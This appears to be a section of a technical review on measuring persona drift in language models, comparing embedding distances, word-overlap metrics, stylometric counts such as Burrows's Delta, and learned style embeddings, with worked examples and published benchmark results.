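The drift scores are not on the same scale as the average distances from these embeddings, such as the 0.09 within a persona and 0.50 between personas when GPT-4o-mini played both speakers. Luo and Laban reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions before measuring the distances, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts differ most. The standard method first subtracts the average of all the vectors, which can change cosine distances a great deal. For example, the vectors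 (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine distance of 0.2. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine distance of 2, the maximum.

It is also unclear which distances were averaged. A note to the results describes the within-persona figure as the average distance between pairs of conversations, while an appendix defines it as the distance from the persona's average vector. For a tight cluster of vectors, the first is about twice the second. This difference is too small to explain the gap between 0.09 and 0.50, but neither number is suitable as a threshold in another study.

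For the retrieval test, Luo and Laban took each conversation, found its nearest neighbour and checked whether the two shared a persona. The personas matched in 96% of cases when GPT-4o-mini was both client and partner, but in only 50% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the partner and GPT-4o-mini remained the client. Each pairing had its own sample of client personas, drawn using the same random scheme. An unlucky sample is very unlikely to halve the accuracy, so the partner's model is the likely cause. A researcher who changes the partner between the reference conversations and the later ones could easily mistake this effect for drift.

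The fall to 50% was an extreme case. With DeepSeek as the partner, accuracy was still 92% when DeepSeek played the client and 93% when Qwen did. With Qwen as the partner and GPT-4o-mini as the client, it was 82%.

Chance accuracy in the test was 2%, which suggests that the test used only some of the dataset's 500 personas. With ten conversations per persona, a random neighbour would share the persona in 9 of 4,999 cases (about 0.2%) if the test used all 500, and in 9 of 499 (about 2%) if it used 50. If it did use only 50, accuracy among all 500 would probably be lower, because each conversation would have many more near neighbours from other personas.

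### What SPASM's distances may be measuring

The differences in topic that may widen the gap between personas could also explain the high retrieval accuracy. One of Luo and Laban's example personas is a 30-year-old accountant in Singapore who wants help with software problems at work. Ten conversations with this client will all mention software, and many will mention accounting. The random scheme has 76 occupations and 44 problem areas, or 3,344 combinations, so most personas in a set of 500 have a combination that no other persona has. A conversation's nearest neighbour could therefore come from the same persona almost every time just because both conversations are about the same subject.

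This is an inference, since Luo and Laban did not test subject matter separately. It is more plausible because they instructed the model that writes the persona descriptions to cover background and current concern and to leave out speaking style. The client also receives general instructions about tone, so some speaking style may still come through. A direct test would be to give several personas the same problem but different speaking styles and check whether retrieval still worked.

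A mathematical appendix proves basic properties of the cosine distance used as the drift score, such as its range from 0 to 2 and its link to squared Euclidean distance. The proofs are correct and show that the score is mathematically well behaved, but they hold for any two non-zero vectors, whatever text the vectors represent. They therefore cannot show that a larger score means a larger change of persona, and the appendix could give the score more authority than it deserves.

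Another appendix tries to make that connection by assuming that embeddings stay about the same when someone paraphrases a text. Harmless rewording would then leave the score near zero, so a high score would have to come from a change in what the persona expresses. This assumption is a problem for personas defined largely by their wording. "Walk the shore. Leave the phone" and "Why not enjoy a lovely phone-free stroll by the sea?" are nearly paraphrases. If paraphrasing had no effect on an embedding, both would have the same one, and the score would not reflect the loss of the keeper's gruffness.

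Real embeddings respond somewhat to tone and wording, and they may change little when a word such as "never" reverses the meaning. Embedding distance is therefore best read as a measure of change in content that is also somewhat sensitive to style. It suits SPASM's probes about values and motives better than it would suit a persona defined mainly by how it talks.

### Word overlap step by step

Word overlap needs no embedding model, and anyone can check the result by hand. For example, the reference "I keep my answers short" and the later answer "I always keep answers brief" have five words each and share three: "I", "keep" and "answers".

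Unigram F1, the single-word score from the PersonaChat study, combines precision (the share of the later answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the later answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both are 3/5 here, so F1 is 0.60. Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words the texts share by the number of different words in the two texts together:

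Jaccard = shared words / words in either text

The two sentences contain seven different words between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. When no word is repeated within a text, Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank pairs in the same order. A Jaccard score lower than the F1 score therefore doesn't mean the texts are less alike.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also counts longer sequences. If pₙ is the share of the later answer's n-word sequences that occur in the reference, the usual version is

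BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word doesn't raise the score. B, the penalty for short answers, is 1 if the later answer is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the later answer. The example sentences share no two-word sequence, so p₂ is 0, which makes BLEU 0 unless the software adds a small correction. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, gives 0.60.

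ROUGE-L, which comes from the evaluation of summaries, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "I keep answers", three words long. Precision divides this length by the length of the later answer, and recall divides it by the length of the reference. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (2018) gives the formula as

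ROUGE-L = (1 + γ²) × recall × precision / (recall + γ² × precision)

γ sets the weight given to recall. With γ = 1, the formula is the same as for F1, and the result is again 0.60. ROUGE-L differs from F1 when the word order changes. "Short answers I keep" shares four words with the reference, for an F1 of 0.89, but only "I keep" is in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 0.44.

All these measures can rank answers badly. The table compares two possible later answers with "I keep my answers short".

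| Later answer | F1 | Jaccard | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I always keep answers brief | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.60 |
| I keep my answers long | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The first answer means nearly the same as the reference and the second means the opposite, yet the second scores higher on every measure. METEOR, a related measure, also matches word stems and synonyms, so it could pair "short" with "brief". But "long" would still be only one mismatch among the second answer's five words.

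Published scores also depend on how the software splits text into words, whether it removes punctuation and whether it ignores common words such as "I" and "my". Some papers multiply the scores by 100. A drift study should use the same software and settings throughout and report them.

### Overlap in role-play benchmarks

Role-play tests have often scored a model by how much its words overlap with a gold answer, a reference response counted as correct. Wang, Peng and colleagues introduced an influential example, RoleBench, in *RoleLLM* (2023). It covers 100 characters and reports ROUGE-L for three kinds of answer, meant to reflect speaking style, accuracy and knowledge about the character.

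Language models wrote the gold answers, so high overlap may partly show that a model writes like the one that produced them. GPT-4 with a role-play prompt wrote the general answers, and the same set-up got the highest English scores for style and accuracy, 57.6 and 53.2 out of 100. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers about the characters' own stories. On those, GPT-4 scored only 32.3, below the 38.1 scored by a 7-billion-parameter model that Wang, Peng and colleagues had trained on RoleBench data.

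The systems also ranked differently by word overlap than by human preference. The commercial chatbot Character.AI scored 41.9 for speaking style, against 32.9 for the trained model, but people preferred the trained model in 52% of comparisons and Character.AI in 30%.

*Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) shows the problem more directly. It uses RoleBench's characters and gold answers to compare models with and without a persona prompt. GPT-4o judges which model wins each comparison, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with the gold answers.

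| Model | Win rate without and with the prompt | ROUGE-L without and with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.7%, 47.6% | 0.106, 0.139 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8%, 65.4% | 0.133, 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4%, 69.3% | 0.142, 0.128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8%, 94.5% | 0.124, 0.110 |

The prompt raised every model's win rate. Word overlap rose for the smallest model, barely changed for the next and fell for the other two. One explanation is that the smallest model often gave poor answers without the prompt, so its better answers contained more of the expected words, while the stronger models could already answer the questions and playing the character led them to phrase things differently. A researcher who used ROUGE-L alone would conclude that the persona prompt had made Qwen3-4B's role-play worse.

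*PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out BLEU and ROUGE because a long role-play has many valid continuations that use different words. It uses a judge model and the cosine similarity between embeddings of the model's line and the character's real next line. Embeddings allow for different wording, but a valid continuation can also differ in content. If the real line changes the subject and the model's line is a joke, the similarity may be low even though both are in character.

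Their benchmark also includes characters who are supposed to change. Chandler in *Friends* starts out afraid of commitment and later becomes a settled husband, so a model that still plays the early Chandler in a late scene is wrong. Comparing the model's line with what the character actually says at that point accounts for the change, whereas comparing it with lines from the first season would reward the model for staying the same.

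Other papers give overlap scores a smaller role. *RoleMRC* (2025) reports BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR alongside BERTScore. *HyPE* (2026) still scores replies on PersonaChat with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, but adds a judge model for persona consistency. On one model, HyPE scored 17.5 on ROUGE-L and the best competing method scored 17.2, but we can infer very little about character from that gap. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci and colleagues call text similarity scores "coarse reference points". The models' ROUGE-L against the real editors' comments never exceeded 0.154, even when the models had seen the editors' earlier comments.

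*Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) describes word overlap with a human reply as a measure of fluency. To measure persona consistency, earlier researchers compared the model's reply with the persona description, using either shared words or embeddings. These comparisons measure how much of the description appears in the reply, but not whether it is relevant, so a model playing a lighthouse keeper would score well even if it mentioned the lighthouse in every answer about tax.

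A drift study can compare a model's answer with its own earlier answer to the same question, rather than with a gold answer, which is one person's or model's idea of a good reply. If the model answers a probe in nearly the same words each time, overlap should be higher than with a gold answer, and a fall more informative. Once the model starts to vary its phrasing, overlap is again hard to interpret because, as *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) argues, different responses can be equally appropriate and very similar ones can be faulty.

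### When exact words matter

Word overlap is the right tool when the words themselves are part of the persona. Wang, Peng and colleagues give the example of a pirate who says "matey" and "ahoy", and treat a character's catchphrases as a separate requirement from its general style. *Role-playing Prompt Framework* (2024) similarly defends ROUGE-L on the grounds that good answers for one character tend to share catchphrases, pronouns and plot details. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for imitating particular people, uses a stricter definition that counts a word, phrase or emoji pattern only if it recurs in the person's history and is peculiar to that person, which excludes common slang.

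Even then, a score for the whole text is usually too coarse. Suppose the keeper ends each answer with "Mind the tide", and a later 57-word answer matches the 60-word reference except that it lacks those three words. Its F1 is still 0.97, but a simple check for the phrase would detect that it is missing.

Listing the catchphrases in advance and counting how often each appears in the early and late answers is better. If "Mind the tide" ends eight of the first ten answers and one of the last ten, the drop is clear and easy to verify. The early rate is a better target than 100%, because a character who uses a catchphrase in every answer has also changed. The list should include likely variants, such as "mind that tide", so that harmless variations aren't counted as losses.

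The same method suits required wording, such as a fixed warning that a medical assistant may have to include or the exact product name that a company's chatbot may have to use. A paraphrase is a failure in these cases, so the check should look for the exact words rather than use a similarity score that can stay high after rewording.

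## Comparing style with counted features and learned style embeddings

The lighthouse keeper's two answers about a free Sunday also differ in ways that have little to do with their subject. The early answer uses "the" three times in 17 words and ends both sentences with a full stop. The late one has no "the" in 25 words and ends its first sentence with an exclamation mark. Two short answers are too little text to measure how often such features occur reliably, but over dozens of answers these differences can form a recognisable style.

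Stylometry developed mainly as a way to identify who wrote disputed texts. Persona research treats the persona as the author. If the keeper's late answers no longer seem to be by the same author as the early ones, the persona may have drifted.

### Counting words and punctuation

Function words such as "the", "of", "you" and "could" hold sentences together, and writers use them mostly without thinking, whatever the subject. One of the methods compared in *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) counts 390 function words and 69 phrases such as "instead of". Each text becomes a list of counts, which a researcher can divide by the text's length to get rates. Researchers can measure punctuation the same way, for example by counting exclamation marks per 100 words or the share of sentences that end in a question mark.

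A lexicon is a list of words and phrases that express one trait. A hedging lexicon might contain "maybe", "perhaps", "I think" and "not sure". If the keeper uses these terms twice in 400 words early on and nine times in 450 words later, the hedging rate rises from 0.5 to 2.0 per 100 words. The researcher can easily print every match to find false ones, such as "I think" in "I think in French". The count also leaves out hedges that nobody put on the list.

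Separate rates show which habit changed, but a drift study often needs a single combined number. Ding and colleagues, for example, combine six features into a style profile. If the raw differences were simply added up, the most common words would dominate the result, because the rate of "the" can easily vary by a whole percentage point, much more than the rate of "perhaps" can.

### Burrows's Delta

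Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, solves this by measuring each difference against how much the word's rate normally varies. The researcher chooses a set of frequent words, usually between 50 and 500 according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), and converts each word's rate in a text to a z-score:

z = (rate in the text − average rate in a corpus) / standard deviation in the corpus

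Delta is the average absolute difference between two texts' z-scores over the n chosen words:

Delta(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

In this invented example with three words, all rates are per 100 words.

| Word | Corpus average | Standard deviation | Early rate | Late rate | Early z | Late z | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
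| you | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| could | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | +2 | 3 |

Delta is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2.0. The rate of "could" changed least in absolute terms, by 0.6, but contributes most to the score because it hardly varies in the corpus.

Subtracting one z-score from the other cancels the corpus averages, so the corpus affects Delta only through the standard deviations. If the standard deviation of "could" were 0.6 instead of 0.2, its contribution would fall from 3 to 1, and Delta would fall to 1.33 even though neither text had changed. A drift study should therefore fix the word list and the standard deviations before scoring any texts. Some software also leaves out the division by n. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) identifies the result as the Manhattan distance between the two lists of z-scores. The ranking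 of text pairs stays the same, but the scores are n times larger.

Delta is 0 when the rates are identical and has no upper limit, so a value of 2.0 means little alone. Authorship researchers get round this by comparing candidates and choosing the one with the lowest Delta. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* also turns the values into probabilities:

probability of candidate j = e^(−c × Delta for j) / sum of e^(−c × Delta) over all candidates

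The constant c sets how strongly the result favours the closest candidate. A drift study could use the keeper's early answers and the model's no-persona answers as the two candidates. With c = 1 and Deltas of 1.2 for the keeper and 0.8 for the no-persona style, the no-persona style would get a probability of 0.60. But the probabilities always add up to 1, so if the model had drifted into a pirate persona, the formula would still split the probability between the keeper and the default assistant. The Deltas would show that neither candidate fits, because both would be high compared with the Delta between two batches of early answers.

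### Character n-gram profiles

Character n-grams need no word list. With n = 4 and a space marking each end, "mind" yields the sequences space-m-i-n, m-i-n-d and i-n-d-space. The first two also occur in "minded", so related word forms partly match. Sequences can also include punctuation, capitals, misspellings and endings such as "-ing", so a profile covers many small habits that nobody listed in advance.

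Most researchers weight the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives less weight to sequences that occur in many texts. In its simplest version,

weight = count in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts that contain the sequence)

In a collection of 40 conversations, the count of a sequence found in all 40 is multiplied by log(40/40) = 0, so that sequence doesn't affect the comparison. The count of a sequence found in four is multiplied by log(40/4), or about 2.3. Cosine similarity then measures how close the weighted lists are, as it does for embeddings.

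This weighting can hide drift when a study follows a single persona. If the collection contains only the keeper's own answers, the keeper's most constant habits get the least weight because they occur in nearly every text, yet losing them would be the clearest sign of drift. The weights should come from a broader collection, such as the 10-billion-token sample of web text that Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti used.

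The profiles also register subject matter. Ten answers about tax forms share the letters of "tax" whoever writes them.

### Eight simulated customers

In October 2026, Konnelly and colleagues published the most thorough test so far of whether such counts can measure a persona. Companies use simulated customers to test customer-service agents, and the test is only as good as the simulation. Konnelly and colleagues wanted a check on the simulated customers that gives the same result every time and needs no judge model.

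Each of the eight personas has two versions. The conventional version lists adjectives such as "hesitant" and "apologetic", with a description and some example phrases. The other version sets a level from none to high for eight features: questions, message length, hedging, politeness, filler words, capitals, chat acronyms such as "lol", and positive or negative tone. It also gives rules for what the model must and must not do. Ten simulator set-ups, nine in text and one in voice, played the customers in conversations with five agents in fields from healthcare to farming. Each persona went through the same five scenarios, which produced 4,103 usable conversations.

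To find out whether the personas were distinct, Konnelly and colleagues joined each customer's messages into one text, built a profile of its sequences of two to four characters, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of conversations. The AUC measures how often a same-persona pair is more similar than a different-persona pair. Suppose three same-persona pairs have similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40, and three different-persona pairs have 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. Comparing each same-persona pair with each different-persona pair gives nine comparisons. The same-persona pair is more similar in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. The AUC depends only on the order of the similarities, so adding 0.1 to all six would leave it unchanged.

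Distinct personas can still be wrong, so a second measure, Kendall's tau, checks whether the customers who were supposed to hedge more did hedge more. If no values are tied,

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose the prompts specify low, medium and high hedging for three personas, and the observed rates are 1, 3 and 2 per 100 words. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A tau of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Konnelly and colleagues used tau-b, a version that allows for ties, and averaged it over the features.

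| Simulator | AUC with adjectives | AUC with feature levels | Tau with adjectives | Tau with feature levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.483 | 0.593 | 0.194 | 0.428 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.153 | 0.573 |
| gemini-3.5-flash, low reasoning | 0.408 | 0.423 | −0.042 | −0.032 |
| gemini-3.5-flash, high reasoning | 0.481 | 0.482 | −0.041 | 0.014 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
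| gemma-4-31b-it | 0.403 | 0.426 | −0.089 | −0.065 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.517 | 0.612 | 0.368 | 0.521 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0.509 | 0.651 | 0.315 | 0.604 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.565 | 0.670 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| gpt-4o-realtime (voice) | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.255 | 0.489 |

The feature levels made a clear difference for six of the ten set-ups and almost no difference for Google's Gemini and Gemma models. More capable models did not respond better. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more in AUC than Claude Opus 5. Several AUCs are below 0.5, probably because two conversations can share a scenario only if their personas differ.

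Even at the best AUC, 0.670, a different-persona pair scored as more similar than a same-persona pair in about a third of comparisons. A measure with this accuracy can be used to compare two ways of writing personas over hundreds of conversations, but it would be wrong far too often if used to detect drift in a single conversation.

Tau was likely to rise with the new prompts because it counts the features they name. A model told to use "lol" a lot will score well if it does. The AUC covers all character sequences, whether or not the prompts mention them, so a rise in both measures is more convincing than a rise in tau alone. Konnelly and colleagues also tested gpt-5-mini with the feature levels but without the list of rules. By their figures, the levels alone accounted for about 70% of the gain in tau but only a third of the gain in AUC.

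The largest gains came in features that a default assistant rarely shows. For chat acronyms, gpt-5-mini's tau rose from 0 with adjectives to 0.838 with feature levels, while for politeness it rose only from 0.602 to 0.737. This suggests that a drift study should watch features such as slang and odd capitals. If a polite persona with these features drifts back towards the default assistant, they should disappear before its politeness does.

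### Personas defined by what they leave out

Two of the eight personas, the tech-savvy expert and the busy multitasker, remained at chance with every simulator. With gpt-5-mini, the anxious inquirer's conversations had an average similarity of 0.648 to each other and 0.482 to other personas' conversations. The tech-savvy expert's conversations were slightly less similar to each other (0.334) than to other personas' conversations (0.380). Konnelly and colleagues explain that these two personas are defined mainly by the absence of markers. A customer who simply gets to the point produces few of the sequences that a profile can match, such as those in apologies and "umm".

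The lighthouse keeper has the same problem, since much of the keeper's gruffness consists of not saying "Great question!" or "I'd be happy to help". An overall style score could miss this, so it is better to list such pleasantries and count them. If the early answers contain none, even a handful in the late answers is a visible change, and we don't need another persona for comparison.

Like any correlation, tau does not detect a uniform shift, such as all eight customers halving their hedging late in the conversation. Konnelly and colleagues did not divide their conversations by time, so their results can't show whether the personas faded. Testing that would require comparing the rates themselves between early and late messages.

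Both measures can also give high scores to unconvincing text. When Konnelly and colleagues read the conversations, they found that the models often showed a feature in the same stock form every time, such as "Thank you so much!" for politeness or "um" at the start of a sentence for hesitation. The customers therefore sounded artificial even though the counts were right. Konnelly and colleagues suggest adding a measure of variety, such as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Two annotators also compared ten pairs of transcripts for each model. Their preferences agreed with the metrics where the effects were largest. With high-reasoning Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, the AUC had risen by only 0.001, yet the annotators had a definite preference in 62% of cases and leaned towards the feature levels.

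### When more consistency is worse

Repetition of this kind raises a consistency score. Eval4Sim, which Bao and colleagues presented at CIKM in November 2026, therefore compares simulated speakers with people. For style, it uses a standard authorship-verification program from a 2023 competition. The program calculates the cosine similarity between TF-IDF profiles of four-character sequences and uses it to predict whether two texts come from the same persona. Eval4Sim then combines five measures of the program's accuracy, including AUC, into one consistency score.

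They run the program on the human conversations in PersonaChat as well, and score each simulation by how close it comes to the human result:

human similarity = 1 − |simulation's consistency − human consistency| / human consistency

If the human score were 0.60, simulations scoring 0.54 and 0.66 would both get 0.90, even though speakers would be too hard to tell apart in one and too easy in the other.

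Bao and colleagues tested ten sets of simulated conversations. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, got a higher raw consistency score than the human speakers, but its human similarity was only 0.919. Qwen3 14B came closest to the human level of consistency, with a similarity of 0.976, but ranked ninth of ten for naturalness, which measures how the conversation flows from turn to turn, so a good style score doesn't guarantee a believable conversation.

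The formula does not show the direction of the error. A developer needs the direction to know whether a score of 0.90 calls for more distinctive personas or less repetitive ones, so it makes sense to report the signed difference too.

In a drift study, the keeper's reference answers can replace the human corpus. Drift tests usually look for late answers that are unusually far from the references. Late answers also deserve attention when they are much closer to one another than the references are to one another, because this can mean that the persona has shrunk to a few stock phrases.

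### Learning style from authors

A style embedding also turns a text into a vector, but a model learns what to encode instead of following a list of features. Training usually relies on the easily applied assumption that texts by the same author are similar in style. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, a widely used model of this kind. LUAR is trained on pairs of texts so that the vectors of texts by the same author move closer together and those of texts by different authors move apart. Only the distances between the resulting vectors are meaningful, not the individual numbers in them.

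Many style models train on three texts at a time: an anchor, a positive that should be close to it and a negative that should be far away. The error to be reduced is

loss = max(0, distance(anchor, positive) − distance(anchor, negative) + margin)

With a distance of 0.30 to the positive, 0.35 to the negative and a margin of 0.10, the loss is 0.05. The negative is further away than the positive, but by less than the margin, so training continues to widen the gap.

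LUAR works on collections of text rather than single sentences. Haining Wang (2026) explains in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey of the field, that it combines several excerpts into one vector and learns how much weight to give each. LUAR therefore suits a block of the keeper's replies better than a single answer, but ten short replies and one long one may get different vectors even if the style is the same.

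If one author in the training data writes about sailing and another about tax, a model can tell them apart without learning anything about style. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested how much LUAR depends on subject matter. They retrained it on texts in which they had masked all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nearly half of all tokens. It still found other texts by the same author almost as well as before. This is good evidence that such a model can learn a great deal from style, though a model trained on unmasked text may still rely on subject matter.

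In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) tried to keep a model from relying on topic to tell authors apart by changing how they chose the posts for comparison. They collected 210,000 training examples from Reddit, each with two posts by one author and a third by somebody else. In one version, the third post came from the same conversation as one of the first two, so both authors were probably writing about the same topic, and topic was little help in telling them apart. In other versions, the third post came from the same forum or from anywhere.

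Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, point out that conversations control the subject only loosely. Two posts in one thread can cover different subjects, and an author can return to a favourite topic in another thread. They had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that mean nearly the same but differ in one of 40 features, such as active voice, contractions, humour or politeness. An active sentence about a handbag might be the anchor, an active sentence about tropical diseases the positive, and the handbag sentence in the passive the negative. Because the anchor shares its subject with the negative rather than the positive, the model can only succeed by learning the feature. They trained the main StyleDistance model half on these sentences and half on Wegmann and colleagues' Reddit examples.

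### Style against content

Wegmann and colleagues also devised STEL-or-Content, which tests whether a model's vectors reflect style more than content. For example, the anchor might be the keeper's "Leave the phone in a drawer, it'll only pester you." One candidate, "Don't bother with the ferry, it's never on time," is also informal but has a different meaning. The other, "It is advisable to store one's telephone in a drawer, as it may prove distracting," is a formal paraphrase of the anchor. The model passes if its vector for the anchor is closer to its vector for the ferry sentence than to its vector for the paraphrase. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

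| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a general language model with no style training | 0.05 |
| Trained with a negative from anywhere | 0.24 |
| Trained with a negative from the same forum | 0.32 |
| Trained with a negative from the same conversation | 0.42 |

Choosing negatives from the same conversation helps, but 0.42 is still below chance, so even this model placed the paraphrase closer in 58% of cases. The test is hard by design, as the paraphrase often repeats most of the anchor's words. Results also differ widely between the features that make up the average. The best model scored 0.69 on formality, 0.24 on complexity, 0.04 on contractions and 0.03 on the use of digits for letters, as in "nb3r".

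Formality and complexity make up 89% of the test items, so they largely determine these averages. Patel and colleagues weight each feature equally and add emoji, which lowers the score of Wegmann and colleagues' model to 0.22. By the same calculation, LUAR scored 0.03, StyleDistance 0.29 and a version of StyleDistance trained only on synthetic sentences 0.31. The 0.42 and 0.29 come from different calculations, so they do not mean that StyleDistance is worse. The test also somewhat disadvantages LUAR by using single sentences.

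An embedding trained on a list of style features works less well when the persona's style is not on the list. When Patel and colleagues retrained the synthetic-only version of StyleDistance without the tested features or anything similar to them, its score fell from 0.31 to 0.18. StyleDistance was trained on politeness and formality, so it may well detect the keeper becoming less gruff, but there is less reason to trust it with a character whose speech is full of nautical inversions.

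Style embeddings can also be sensitive to minor typographic details. Wegmann and colleagues sorted about 14,800 posts into seven clusters by their style vectors. One cluster consisted mostly of posts without final punctuation. In another, 90% of posts used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, compared with almost none elsewhere. In a third, 72% contained line breaks. These details help identify Reddit users, but in a chatbot they may only reflect a change in how it formats its answers. It is therefore sensible to standardise apostrophes and line breaks, then rescore the texts to see how much of the drift remains.

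### Current style models

STEB (June 2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods, covering 40 models and 96 datasets in seven languages. No model came first on everything. The table shows part of the English results. Both verification columns give the AUC for deciding whether two passages have the same author. The passages' subjects can help with this in the easy version but not in the hard one. The last column gives accuracy on tests that, like STEL-or-Content, include a distractor with the same subject but a different style.

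| Model | Easy verification | Hard verification | Style against content |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, trained on authors from several kinds of source | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| LUAR (Reddit version) | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' model | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| StyleDistance | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

STAR and LUAR do best when subject matter helps identify an author, but fall behind the other models when it doesn't. Wegmann and colleagues' model or StyleDistance is probably the better choice for measuring persona drift, because a conversation can change subject while the persona stays the same. StyleDistance's lead over the other model is less certain than it looks, because it was trained on some of the datasets used for the last column. Without those datasets, its lead shrinks to about two percentage points.

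Rivera Soto and colleagues also tested ordinary sentence embeddings on STEB. The best of those in their main results scored 41.8 out of 100 overall, while LUAR scored 50.8. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models for comparing meaning, scored 34.7, lower than a plain count of function words at 36.5. A better general embedding model therefore won't necessarily be better at measuring a persona's writing style.

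Simple counts remain competitive for some purposes. Character and word n-grams scored 41.5 overall, about the same as the best sentence embedding. When Rivera Soto and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could recover basic linguistic features from each representation, accuracy was 55.7% for n-grams and 57.9% for StyleDistance. For a persona with well-defined habits, direct counts may work nearly as well as learned embeddings, and they are much easier to explain.

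How researchers handle long texts can change how the models rank. On authorship tests in other languages, a multilingual model called MSR ranked first when Rivera Soto and colleagues cut off each text at a fixed length. When they instead split the texts into chunks and averaged the vectors, StyleDistance and the model from Wegmann and colleagues ranked higher. Anyone publishing a drift score should state which method they used.

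### The underlying model's own style

A style score can also pick up habits of the underlying language model rather than the persona. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyse political statements under the same role prompt, with any mention of their identity removed. Qwen and Llama models supplied texts for a fifth class, "unknown". Dietrich then trained a small language model, T5, to identify the source of each text.

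T5 reached a macro F1 of 0.978 on 24 statements it had never seen. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, and a perfect score is 1. The models' habits were still visible despite the shared role. GPT-5.2, for instance, kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

Every model had the same role, so the result doesn't show that the model matters more than the persona. A direct comparison would have to vary both. Dietrich also generated all the texts at a temperature of 0.3, and more random output might be harder to identify.

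How strongly a score reflects the underlying model also depends on the method. Dietrich calculated plain TF-IDF cosine similarities for the same kind of text. The average similarity was 0.589 for two analyses of the same statement by the same model, 0.104 for the same model on different statements, and 0.082 for different models. Cosine similarity therefore barely separated the models, although T5 could identify them almost perfectly after training.

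Style embeddings may fall in between, since they are trained to pick up any habit that identifies a writer. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, used Wegmann and colleagues' model in a set-up much like a drift test. Each of 600 items had 500 words by a human author and two continuations, one by the same author and one by GPT-4o, which was told to imitate the style. Abbas chose the continuation whose vector was closer to the opening. This method was right 82% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o as a judge. It made no mistakes on podcast transcripts but was right only 55% of the time on academic prose, close to guessing. Formal academic writing probably leaves less room for individual habits, so a persona that speaks in that register may also be hard to track.

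A small experiment can show whether a style score depends more on the model or on the persona. Two models each answer the same probes, once as the lighthouse keeper and once as a pirate. If the first model's keeper answers score as more similar to its own pirate answers than to the second model's keeper answers, the score depends more on the model. In that case, switching models between the reference answers and the later ones could look like severe drift.

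The opposite error, missing real drift, is easier to overlook. When one model writes all the answers, its writing habits keep early and late answers similar even after the persona is gone, so a small distance is weak evidence that the keeper persona has lasted. Comparing the late answers with the same model's no-persona answers avoids this problem. If they are closer to the no-persona answers than to the early keeper answers, the persona has probably faded, however small the distances are.

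## What the scores track when checked against human ratings

Embedding distance, word overlap and style measures can rank the same pairs of answers differently, so it helps to know which ones match readers' judgments. The most detailed comparison is in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They wanted to know whether different language models give increasingly similar answers, and first tested what makes two answers seem similar to a reader.

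### Meaning and form

Qiu and colleagues took 90 pairs of chatbot answers to open-ended questions, such as a request for a film title and its literal opposite. The pairs covered a wide range of embedding similarity, excluding the lowest and highest 5%. Few pairs differed in layout, so they edited some answers to vary the headings, bullet points and stock opening or closing phrases without changing the content.

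Three of the eight raters scored each pair of answers. They first rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they say it, including layout, sentence construction and tone). They got the instructions for the second round only after finishing the first, so the distinction could not influence their overall scores.

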